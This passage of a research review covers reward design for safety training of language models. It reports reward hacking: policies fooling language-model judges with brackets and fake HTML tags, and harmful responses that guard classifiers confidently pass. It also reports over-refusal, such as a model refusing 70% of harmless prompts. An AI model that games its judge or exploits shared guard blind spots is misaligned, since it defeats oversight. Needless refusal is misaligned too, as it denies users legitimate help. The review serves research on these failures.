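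Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Of the 310 late in that run, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists this pattern and subtle help with everyday harms, such as invasions of privacy, among the common errors of a guard model under development. The third response in the hypothetical case of the man looking for his former partner combines the two.

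### Attack success and helpfulness

Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem with the binary reward. HarmBench's attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model complies with. AlpacaEval's win rate is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to the original model's on ordinary instructions. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. The table gives the results of both runs at the end of training.

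| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | AlpacaEval win rate | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Binary | 16.3%, 16.7% | 27.5%, 33.9% | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% | 42.8%, 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 24.0% | 50% | 17.9% |
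| Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 16.8%, 19.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 44.1%, 46.5% | 70.2%, 26.6% |

The binary reward nearly halved attack success on Llama, so a developer who relied on HarmBench would have accepted it. In the second pair of runs, attack success at the final checkpoint was almost the same with both rewards. But the final checkpoint is a noisy measure. At the earlier checkpoints (steps 100, 200 and 300), attack success was lower with the probability reward in both pairs of runs, averaging 7.3% against 18.7% with the binary reward.

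Both forms of the reward made the models much less helpful. On ordinary prompts they only discouraged refusals, so a thin answer received the same reward as a thorough one. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283 in the two probability runs. Adding Jev's helpfulness rating on the non-harmful prompts made Llama's answers better than the original model's, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered most of its lost helpfulness. Needless refusals remained a problem, and in one run with the helpfulness reward, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard.

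### Other judges miss the same responses

A second judge helps only if it catches harmful responses that the first one misses. In the human-labelled test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29. With thresholds chosen so that each judge was unsure equally often, Llama Guard 3 missed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard missed 33. Of the 30 that Jev missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard also missed 16. If the errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would have shared about three misses.

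Human annotators identified ten confident misses among responses from late in training. The study's second judge, the cheap model gpt-4o-mini, caught none of them. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did little better. Each caught one, and it was the same one. The model had produced these responses while training against Jev, so they might be harder to judge than ordinary harmful text.

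Research on judges in general also finds that their errors overlap. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when Jev was most confidently wrong, language-model judges nearly always made the same mistake, roughly twice as often as expected if their errors were unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges' errors were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent judges. Using more capable models does not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as their capability rises.

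Some of this overlap may exist only because certain cases are hard for every judge. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often different defences against jailbreaks failed on the same harmful behaviours. Among the defences other than the one guard model, 71% of the association disappeared after accounting for how easily the undefended model could be made to produce each behaviour. The guard's failures overlapped with those of the other defences less than this difficulty predicted. Comparing Jev's overlap with the three misses expected by chance therefore probably overstates how much the judges have in common. The reason for the overlap hardly matters for training, though, because a response that both judges pass earns the full reward from both.

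### How much of the passed harm is real?

The evidence for escape under the binary reward comes from only two runs on one model. The significance test resamples prompts, so it doesn't capture how much the result might vary between training runs. Lee and colleagues also trained both models on yes/no verdicts from gpt-4o-mini. The amount of passed harm rose on Llama and fell on Qwen2.5-7B, but the change wasn't significant in any of the four runs. The effect may therefore depend on the model as well as the reward.

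When the researchers later split the prompts by subject, the rise was also significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two binary runs, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the other prompts. Health prompts were only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so they account for roughly a third of the overall rise. The rest comes from increases small enough to be chance. By gpt-oss's labels, total passed harm rose in both binary runs, but the change on health prompts was not significant.

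A more basic problem is that the amounts depend on Qwen3Guard's harm labels. Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two probability runs on Llama. Of these, 60 were responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled "unsafe" or "controversial". The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of the 60 (13.3%), and for two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled "unsafe", the category used in the main results. Qwen3Guard thus overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

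If the same ratio held in the binary runs, a rise of 1.5 points would amount to about 0.2 points of harm that people recognize. The audit did not include a binary run, so the ratio for those runs is unknown. If a larger share of the passed responses in those runs is truly harmful, the effect is bigger than this estimate.

The human labels are uncertain too. The two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the ten confident misses was labeled harmful by both. The strongest judges caught only one of the ten, but that may be due as much to the cases being disputed as to weaknesses in the judges.

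So the finding that the probability reward leads to less passed harm than the binary reward is more credible than the size of the difference. The binary runs ended with three to seven times as much passed harm as the matching probability runs, and the probability reward also did better on HarmBench, which uses a separate classifier. It is unknown how much of that gap is harm that most people would recognize.

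### Other comparisons of graded and binary rewards

Lee and colleagues' experiment may be the only one that changes the form of a safety reward while holding the judge fixed. *RUBAS* (2026) compares a detailed scoring rubric with binary verdicts from Qwen3Guard for training AI agents, which changes both the judge and the form. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used binary safety rewards without a graded version for comparison. Half of its groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe, and on difficult prompts the unsafe responses persisted and became more varied. The judge correctly gave the unsafe responses a reward of zero, so this isn't escape. When a whole group was unsafe, the model had no safe response in it to learn from.

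*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison outside safety. The same judge assessed answers to medical and scientific questions, either with true/false verdicts on a list of criteria or with ratings from 0 to 10. Models trained on the ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of two judges, they did better in 7 of 8, although that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts. The ratings produced fewer ties, which is a more likely source of the benefit than accuracy. This contrast is milder than the one between Jev's probability and a single cut, because the true/false verdicts were added up over several criteria and so even the coarser reward had intermediate values.

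A few grades might be enough to recover some of the information that pass/fail verdicts lose. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats a verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. Stretching all the scores away from the cutoff, or squeezing them toward it, changes no pass/fail verdicts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a middle grade adds a second cutoff that makes the change detectable. But even with a continuous score, a policy can't be told apart from a better one if it raises its score on every criterion in the same proportions as real improvement would. Cole could construct such a case but did not find one in ordinary training. Nobody has yet tested a safety reward with three or five levels against both a binary reward and one that uses a probability.

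Experiments in mathematics show that a graded reward can fail badly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, using a judge's calibrated probability that the answer was correct as the reward. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges accepted 16–56% of wrong answers at the start and 47–99% later in training. No pairing improved accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, so the number of accepted wrong answers rose too. More accurate judges were fooled less. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports another experiment outside safety, in which a verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the proportion of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

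A likely reason for the difference is that a model can nearly always refuse a harmful request but can't always solve a math problem. When a model can easily earn the reward honestly, training is less likely to teach it to cheat. Consistent with this, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that models learned to exploit a judge's errors only on hard problems. The first error they exploited was the one with the highest product of two rates, how often the model already made the error and how often the judge accepted it.

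In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model lost no reward for refusing harmful requests, because the helpfulness reward applied only to other prompts. The hybrid reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does penalize such refusals, which should make escape more likely. Escape might explain part of the gap between WildGuard's and Qwen3-235B's safety ratings of the hybrid model. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both passed some of the same harmful responses in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so the two guards share a blind spot. To tell whether the Qwen team's model learned to exploit it, we would need to know how the number of such responses changed during training.

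## When does a reward that levels off help?

A reward that levels off can help if it rises steeply at the scores where training starts and flattens at the higher scores the policy reaches later, where a reward model tends to be least reliable. Several studies of preference reward models report less reward hacking with this kind of reward. A saturated safety classifier, however, may already be flat where training starts.

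Models still learn to hack unbounded preference rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write short stories with a reward model's raw score as its reward. That score kept rising, but the model's result on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic". The paper's remedy adds a penalty for each such habit as it appears. A simpler remedy changes only the curve that turns the score into a reward.

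### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, last revised in November 2026, compared several such curves. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They concluded that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), draws reference responses from the starting model and compares the policy's response with each of them. If r(x, y) is the reward model's raw score for response y to prompt x, the reward is

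average over the references of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that annotators would prefer the policy's response to that reference. A reward of 0.5 means the response is about as good as the starting model's, and a reward near 1 means annotators would nearly always prefer it. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant that a preference model can add to all its scores for a prompt. Fu and colleagues used ten references per prompt, but one worked about as well. A sigmoid of the raw score, with no reference, did much worse.

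They tested PAR mainly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward still to come. The critic learns more easily if that total doesn't vary too much. Suppose each token's reward lies between −1 and 1, and a reward k tokens ahead is discounted by a factor of γ^k. The total then lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). A quantity confined to an interval of length L has a variance of at most L²/4, so the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

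Fu and colleagues set γ to 0.999, which makes this limit a million, far too loose to explain anything. Apart from a small KL penalty, the only reward comes at the last token and lies between 0 and 1, so a tighter limit on its variance is 0.25. Both limits hold for any reward with the same range, whatever its curve, so they support bounding the reward but not using a sigmoid in particular.

### The test on Gemma2-2B

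For the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples from a general preference dataset. The reward model matched the dataset's preferences on about 70% of test pairs. After the models had trained for one pass through the data, another language model judged their answers against the starting model's on AlpacaEval. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the effect of answer length on the judge.

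| Reward | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model, for comparison | 50% |
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% |

The model trained on the unshaped score had stopped making sense. When a user asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, one such model produced a meaningless string of technical and celestial words.

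Min-max scaling, which rescales scores linearly to fit a fixed range, came within four points of PAR. So most of the improvement over the unshaped score may come from controlling the reward's size. PAR's curve mattered more in longer training. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell under min-max scaling but stayed high under PAR.

The gap between 70.8% and 0.1% also depends on when training stopped. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run, so an unshaped run stopped at the right moment would have done far better than 0.1%. PAR's main practical benefit is that the developer doesn't have to time the stop so precisely.

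### Chosen and accidental saturation

A developer who uses PAR chooses where the reward levels off by centring the sigmoid on the starting model's scores. The position of a saturated classifier's flat region is instead a by-product of how the classifier learned to separate safe from unsafe text.

Suppose two typical responses from a policy to some prompt have raw scores of 5 and 7 at the start of training, and two typical responses score 11 and 13 after long training. The table shows the difference in reward within each pair when the same sigmoid is centred at each of three scores.

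| Raw scores | Centred at 6 | Centred at 0 | Centred at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 (start of training) | 0.46 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 11 and 13 (late in training) | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.46 |

A sigmoid centred at 6 gives a strong signal at the start of training and a weak one late in training, as PAR is designed to do. If the sigmoid is centred at 0 instead, these responses get rewards of 0.993 and 0.999 from the start, as they might from a guard that already rates nearly everything the policy writes as safe. The initial difference between the two rewards is then 80 times smaller than with the sigmoid centred at 6. If the policy's responses were split evenly between the two scores, the minimum training time that Razin and colleagues proved would be about 19 times as long.

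Centring the sigmoid at 12 is worse in another way, because the policy learns slowly at first and the signal becomes strong only at high scores, where the reward model is least reliable. Fu and colleagues tried a shifted sigmoid of this general kind, with a slow start and abrupt saturation, and reward hacking followed. Bounding the reward therefore doesn't prevent hacking if the curve bends in the wrong place.

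They also checked where their reward model stopped being reliable. The preference probability tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8 and less closely above that. The sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its maximum at 0.8 and falls to 19% only at 0.95. PAR therefore gradually reduces the incentive to exploit unreliable scores but doesn't eliminate it.

In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) accidentally saturated their reward while training video generators to produce more realistic motion. Their reward model was a binary classifier that distinguished real videos from generated ones. When they used its sigmoid output as the reward, the advantages shrank to almost nothing when the classifier was confident, and training stalled. Their method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so nothing compensated for the sigmoid's compression. Raw logits gave well-separated advantages,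 which they clipped to a fixed range. Clipping also flattens the signal, but the developer chooses the range, and they clip only after subtracting the average reward of the current videos.

### The earlier log-sigmoid transformation

The idea of centring a score on a reference response before flattening it is older than PAR. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a similar curve from a definition of the goal. They call a response "good" if annotators would prefer it to a reference, and they want the trained policy to behave like the starting model restricted to good responses. Since training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability of being good:

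log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

The transformed score rises almost linearly with the raw score well below the reference and is nearly flat well above it. If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, then with a penalty weight of 1, the raw score multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10, while the transformed score multiplies it by only about 1.01. The smaller change is more sensible if the reward model can't reliably tell the two responses apart.

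In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score at every distance from the starting model. One experiment used a preference model for harmlessness, with variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. Under the raw score, the policy increasingly told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, and the transformation greatly reduced this. The benefit again depended on where the reward leveled off. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than the raw score, and they note that training saturates too early if the reference is set too low.

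Fu and colleagues got a poorer result from a log-sigmoid reward, 47.6%, slightly below the starting model. This may be because the log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so a very bad response can still get a large negative reward.

Guards are trained on labels for single responses, so the same derivation gives log p for them, with no reference response. This assumes that p is an accurate probability, which it isn't when a guard confidently misses an unsafe response.

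### Flattening a harmlessness reward

Flattening seems especially suitable for harmlessness, since a response that is already harmless gains little from becoming more so. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested this on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their baseline reward added a harmlessness score to a helpfulness score, both from preference models. They replaced the harmlessness score r with log(r + 1) when r was above zero and with 2r when it was below. The logarithm has no upper limit, but each further increase in r adds less to the reward.

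In an answer about hot-dog toppings, the baseline model included a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. The model trained on the transformed reward suggested onions and garlic powder. The table shows how often a larger model preferred each variant to the baseline, counting each tie as half a win.

| Change to the harmlessness score | Preferred for harmlessness | Preferred for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
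| Steeper below zero and flatter above | 61% | 52% |
| Steeper below zero only | 57% | 59% |
| Flatter above zero only | 57% | 27% |

The steeper penalty on harmful responses improved both harmlessness and helpfulness by itself. Adding the flattening raised harmlessness by another four points but lowered helpfulness by seven. Flattening alone produced a model that often avoided answering the question. This is hard to explain, because a flatter harmlessness score should leave more weight on helpfulness. The experiment gives little reason to attribute the improvement to the flat part of the curve.

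### When a step is the best reward

In theory, an even more abrupt curve can be best. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when training includes a KL penalty of weight β, the best reward between 0 and B is a step, with B for every response above a threshold of true quality and 0 for every response below it. Training can multiply a response's relative probability by at most e^(B/β), and average quality rises most if every better-than-average response gets the full multiplier and every worse one gets none. The threshold is the resulting policy's average quality on a given prompt, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

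This does not justify pass/fail safety rewards, because a guard's threshold is normally the same for every prompt. If all the responses to a prompt already pass, the step gives them the same reward and so changes nothing. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows each response's true quality and that training reaches its optimum. It does not account for the difficulty of learning from a few sampled responses. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the step with a sigmoid centred at the threshold, because a step is too sensitive to small changes in score.

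They tested the sigmoid by steering models as they generated text, without training the policy. In one test with Qwen3-8B, the average quality score was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with the raw reward and 3.37 with the centred sigmoid. Capping the raw reward at B gave only 2.96, because the cap erased differences among good responses. With a second steering method, the cap did no harm (3.29, against 3.26 for the raw reward and 3.40 for the sigmoid). The same reward model steered and scored the responses, so hacking could still explain the higher scores. In a separate check, GPT-4 rated the sigmoid's responses as equal or better in about two thirds of comparisons.

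The e^(B/β) limit did not restrict PAR in practice. Fu and colleagues used a β of 0.005, so a reward between 0 and 1 could still change relative probabilities by a factor of up to e^200. PAR's benefit in their runs therefore probably came from steadier and slower training rather than a safer final optimum. A sigmoid also preserves order, so without a KL penalty the response with the highest raw score still earns the highest reward, even if it is an exploit.

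### Why the benefit shrinks under GRPO

PAR prevented the most serious failures under PPO. On a dialogue dataset, the unshaped reward eventually drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero and caused a collapse in Llama-3.1-8B, while PAR kept both stable. Under GRPO, which has no critic to destabilize, Fu and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unshaped reward and ended near 0.62 with PAR, so PAR reduced the reward hacking but didn't stop it. Gemma2-2B was stable with both rewards. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 for PAR.

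GRPO's normalization also undoes much of the flattening. Suppose five responses have raw scores of 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 above the reference. The sigmoid shrinks the range of their rewards from 2 to 0.016, a factor of about 130. But after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the best response's advantage is 1.07, compared with 1.41 without the sigmoid. The sigmoid still changes the relative spacing of the responses, but it barely reduces the size of the update.

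In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking in image generation to this amplification of tiny differences. Training had made pictures oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They replaced each image's score with its win rate against the other images in its group, as judged by a pairwise preference model. This reward also lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't level off as the policy improves, because the other images in the group improve too. Without ties, the average win rate in every group is 0.5. Hacking fell substantially, so a reward can reduce hacking without leveling off during training, although the new reward model may account for some of the improvement.

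### Applying this to a guard

None of these experiments trained a language model against a safety classifier. The closest ones used preference models for harmlessness, which are trained to rank responses, unlike safety classifiers.

A developer could apply PAR's formula to a guard's logits. In the hypothetical case of the man looking for his former partner, all three responses have logits near 7. If the starting model's usual response also has a logit near 7, each would get a reward of about 0.5, on the steepest part of the curve. But the reward would also magnify any errors in how the guard's logits rank the responses.

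Centring the reward on the starting model also makes it measure improvement over that model. If the model usually answers a dangerous request in full, a response that leaves out one step could earn well over 0.5 while remaining harmful. Improvement is a reasonable target for general helpfulness, but a safety reward also needs a fixed standard, such as the canned refusal in the 2024 harmlessness experiment, which may be far from the policy's starting scores.

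## Does smoothing the classifier or the training fix the problem?

Smoothing only partly fixes the problem. It can make a classifier's gradient more reliable and delay reward hacking, but most forms don't restore the score differences that saturation removes.

Researchers use "smooth" for three properties. A classifier's response is smooth if small changes to a text change the score only a little. Its gradient is smooth if similar texts have similar gradients. A policy's training objective is smooth, or flat, if small changes to the policy's parameters barely change the expected reward.

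### What a Lipschitz bound limits

A function f has a Lipschitz bound L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains how such bounds can certify a classifier against small changes to its input. Suppose the bound is 2, so a guard's logit changes by at most 2 when the vectors that represent the text move by a distance of 1. If a text has a "safe" logit of 6, no move shorter than 3 can reverse the verdict. This also holds when the verdict is wrong, so a harmful response with a "safe" logit of 6 would still be classified as safe after any such move.

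A Lipschitz bound limits how sharply a score can change, but it doesn't create slope on a plateau. A classifier that gives every text the same score satisfies the bound with L = 0. A saturated score is also extremely smooth by this measure. If the logit has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the slope of the probability near a logit of 10 is at most about 2 × 0.000045, or 0.00009.

A tight Lipschitz bound can reduce saturation by limiting the size of the logits. If every text lies within a distance of 3 from the decision boundary, a bound of 2 keeps the logits between −6 and 6, and a bound of 1 keeps them between −3 and 3. The sigmoid is about 18 times steeper at 3 than at 6. But if the tighter bound divides all the logits by the same constant, any texts the classifier ranked in the wrong order stay in that order.

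Developers usually control the bound layer by layer. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), multiplying these norms gives an upper bound for a feedforward network, so layers with norms of 2, 3 and 1.5 give a bound of 9. Developers can penalize large norms during training or use spectral normalization, which divides each matrix by its norm. No published study appears to have tried either method on a text guard and then measured how saturated its scores were.

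### Accurate predictions with wrong gradients

Steering depends on the classifier's gradient, which can be wrong even when the predictions are nearly perfect. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, proved this by adding a fine ripple to the true probability p(y | x) that an input x has label y:

predicted probability = p(y | x) · (1 + δ sin(n x₁))

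Here x₁ is one coordinate of the input, δ is the ripple's height and n is its frequency. The ripple changes the prediction by at most a fraction δ, but it changes the gradient of the log-probability by up to about δn. If δ is 1/n, raising n makes the predictions nearly perfect while the gradient error stays the same size. If δ is 1/√n, the predictions still improve as n rises, but the gradient error grows without limit.

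They simulated this with 50 coordinates and true probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. With δ = 1/n, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.34, close to the squared true gradient in the middle of the range (0.36). With δ = 1/√n, the same increase in n raised the gradient error from about 4 to about 300.

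This classifier isn't saturated, so its wrong gradient is a separate problem from a vanishing gradient. A developer who scales up a vanishing gradient to compensate for saturation would also amplify any small fluctuations that make it wrong.

Sahu and colleagues then proved that good predictions do guarantee good gradients if the classifier is twice differentiable and its gradient and curvature stay within limits that the true label probabilities also satisfy. For inputs with d coordinates, a KL divergence of ε² then keeps the mean squared gradient error below roughly a constant times dε. Reducing the KL divergence a hundredfold lowers this bound only tenfold, and they proved that no better rate is possible in general.

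Sahu and colleagues also trained two classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in their activation functions, which were smooth in one and had sharp corners in the other. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their losses were almost identical. The smoother classifier had smaller gradients, and a diffusion model guided by it produced more digits that a separate classifier recognized. This fits the theory, although the researchers acknowledge that some of its conditions may not hold for typical deep networks.

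The guarantee would barely help with a saturated guard even if the conditions held. It concerns the gradient of the true log-probability, which is close to zero where nearly everyone would agree that a text is safe. The KL divergence is also an average over inputs, so it can be small even if the classifier is confidently wrong about a rare kind of text.

### Guidance from adversarially trained classifiers

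Image researchers were looking for more reliable gradients before this theory existed. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label deliberately altered inputs correctly. They added diffusion noise to each training image, then altered it in up to seven small gradient steps, stopping as soon as the classifier mislabeled it. They then trained the classifier on the altered image with the original label.

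An earlier proof showed that under ordinary training, a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training prevents this because the gradients determine how the training inputs are altered, and therefore the loss. The ordinary classifier's gradients looked largely like noise, while the adversarially trained classifier's gradients highlighted recognizable features of the object.

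The images improved less. The table shows results for 50,000 generated ImageNet images. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

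In a survey with 5,018 answers, people preferred the robust classifier's image 40.4% of the time and the ordinary classifier's 32.4%, and had no preference the rest of the time. In a few cases, the ordinary classifier's image had better lighting and focus.

The recipe is still in use, for example in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026). It lengthens training, which in *GradCheck* (2024) took about 16 minutes for a robust classifier and 2 minutes for an ordinary one. Classifier-free guidance, an alternative, needs no separate classifier, but *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* points out that developers then have to retrain the diffusion model to add a new condition.

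Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, consider it impractical to train an equally robust reward model for human preferences because it would need to be larger and require more labelled data. They leave the reward model unchanged and replace each image's score with the lowest score within a small distance of it, which they estimate by taking one gradient step toward lower scores. This reduced reward hacking in their experiments. They also found that the more sharply the score fell within that distance, the lower the images scored on two other reward models (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). But both quantities change as training proceeds, so the correlations don't establish that sharpness caused the lower scores.

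Unlike a Lipschitz bound, taking the lowest nearby score can restore some slope on a plateau. For a linear probe with weight vector w, the lowest logit within a distance ρ is s − ρ‖w‖, where s is the original logit, so the method shifts the sigmoid's plateaus but doesn't remove them. With a shift of 5, a text with a logit of 10 gets the slope of a logit of 5, which is about 150 times steeper. But the same shift moves an unsafe text from −5 to −10, where the sigmoid is flat again.

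### Penalizing the policy's gradient

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward unchanged and smooth the policy's training instead. If J is the expected reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, they maximize

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They never differentiate the reward model. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they compute the policy gradient at the current parameters and at slightly shifted ones, using the same sampled responses. In one experiment this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

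They argue that this keeps training where the reward is accurate. The penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the reward. At such a maximum, similar responses from the policy should rarely get very different rewards. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, any large gap in their rewards must be an error, and the policy should run into fewer of these errors at a flat maximum.

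Suppose the true quality of similar responses differs by at most a, and let P be the probability that two sampled responses are similar but have rewards more than K apart. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(a))² P

If a is 0.5, K is 3 and P is 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. Reducing P lowers this minimum, but the reward can still be wrong in other ways. For example, a reward that is the same for every response has no such gaps but predicts preferences no better than a coin toss. The proof also assumes a policy that chooses points in a continuous space with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens.

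The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models. In one set, the reward came from a preference model, and GPT-4.1 nano compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. In the others, the models solved school math problems from GSM8K, and the reward came from either an automatic check or a small language model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows win rates for the first set and accuracy for the others.

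| Reward and model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Preference model, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Preference model, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Automatic check, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Automatic check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
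| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty helped most with the language-model judge. Without regularization, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its gradient grew as the hacking began. Even with the penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 15 points lower with the judge than with the automatic check.

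A separate experiment on summarization supports the link between flatness and accuracy more directly. Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy. Between resets, after the reward stabilized, both the policy's gradient and the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses fell. The resets raised Pythia-1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made almost no difference to the strongest of the four models tested.

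Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient penalty may favour regions where the reward is flat but wrong. The penalty could then cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be a misleading sign that training is going well. They didn't observe this and knew of no reward with such regions, but a saturated guard may well have them. If nearly all of a policy's responses to a prompt are harmful ones that the guard confidently scores as safe, at 0.999, the expected reward is close to its maximum and the gradient is close to zero.

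### Why flatness can be both a fault and a goal

Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows training because it keeps the policy's gradient small. Gradient regularization, however, is meant to keep the gradient small. These ideas don't conflict, because the gradient can be small for different reasons.

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, and it picks the better one with probability q. If the policy has one adjustable logit, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that logit is q(1 − q)Δ.

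| Situation | q | Δ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy has learned to choose the better response | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| The score barely separates the responses | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The gradient penalty is almost the same whether the policy has settled or the classifier has saturated, but the policy has learned something only in the first case. The penalty can't help when the classifier has saturated, because the penalty's effect fades along with the gradient. To find out which has happened, a developer can score a fixed set of responses that people have already ranked by harm. If the scores separate those responses clearly, the gradient is probably small because the policy has settled.

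*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) seeks a flat objective by shifting the policy's parameters to an unfavourable nearby point and updating the policy with the gradient computed there. With binary rewards for mathematics, this increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts, without lowering its single-attempt accuracy. Their analysis suggests that the method keeps rarer correct answers from disappearing, which might slow a policy's drift toward one stock refusal. But a harmful response that the classifier confidently labels safe also gets a reward of 1, so the method could preserve rare harmful responses.

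### Adversarial training on text

Most tests of smoother or more robust scoring for text use preference reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. The policy succeeded against three leading reward models in 79–100% of the cases that people checked. One model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and another gave high scores to text without punctuation.

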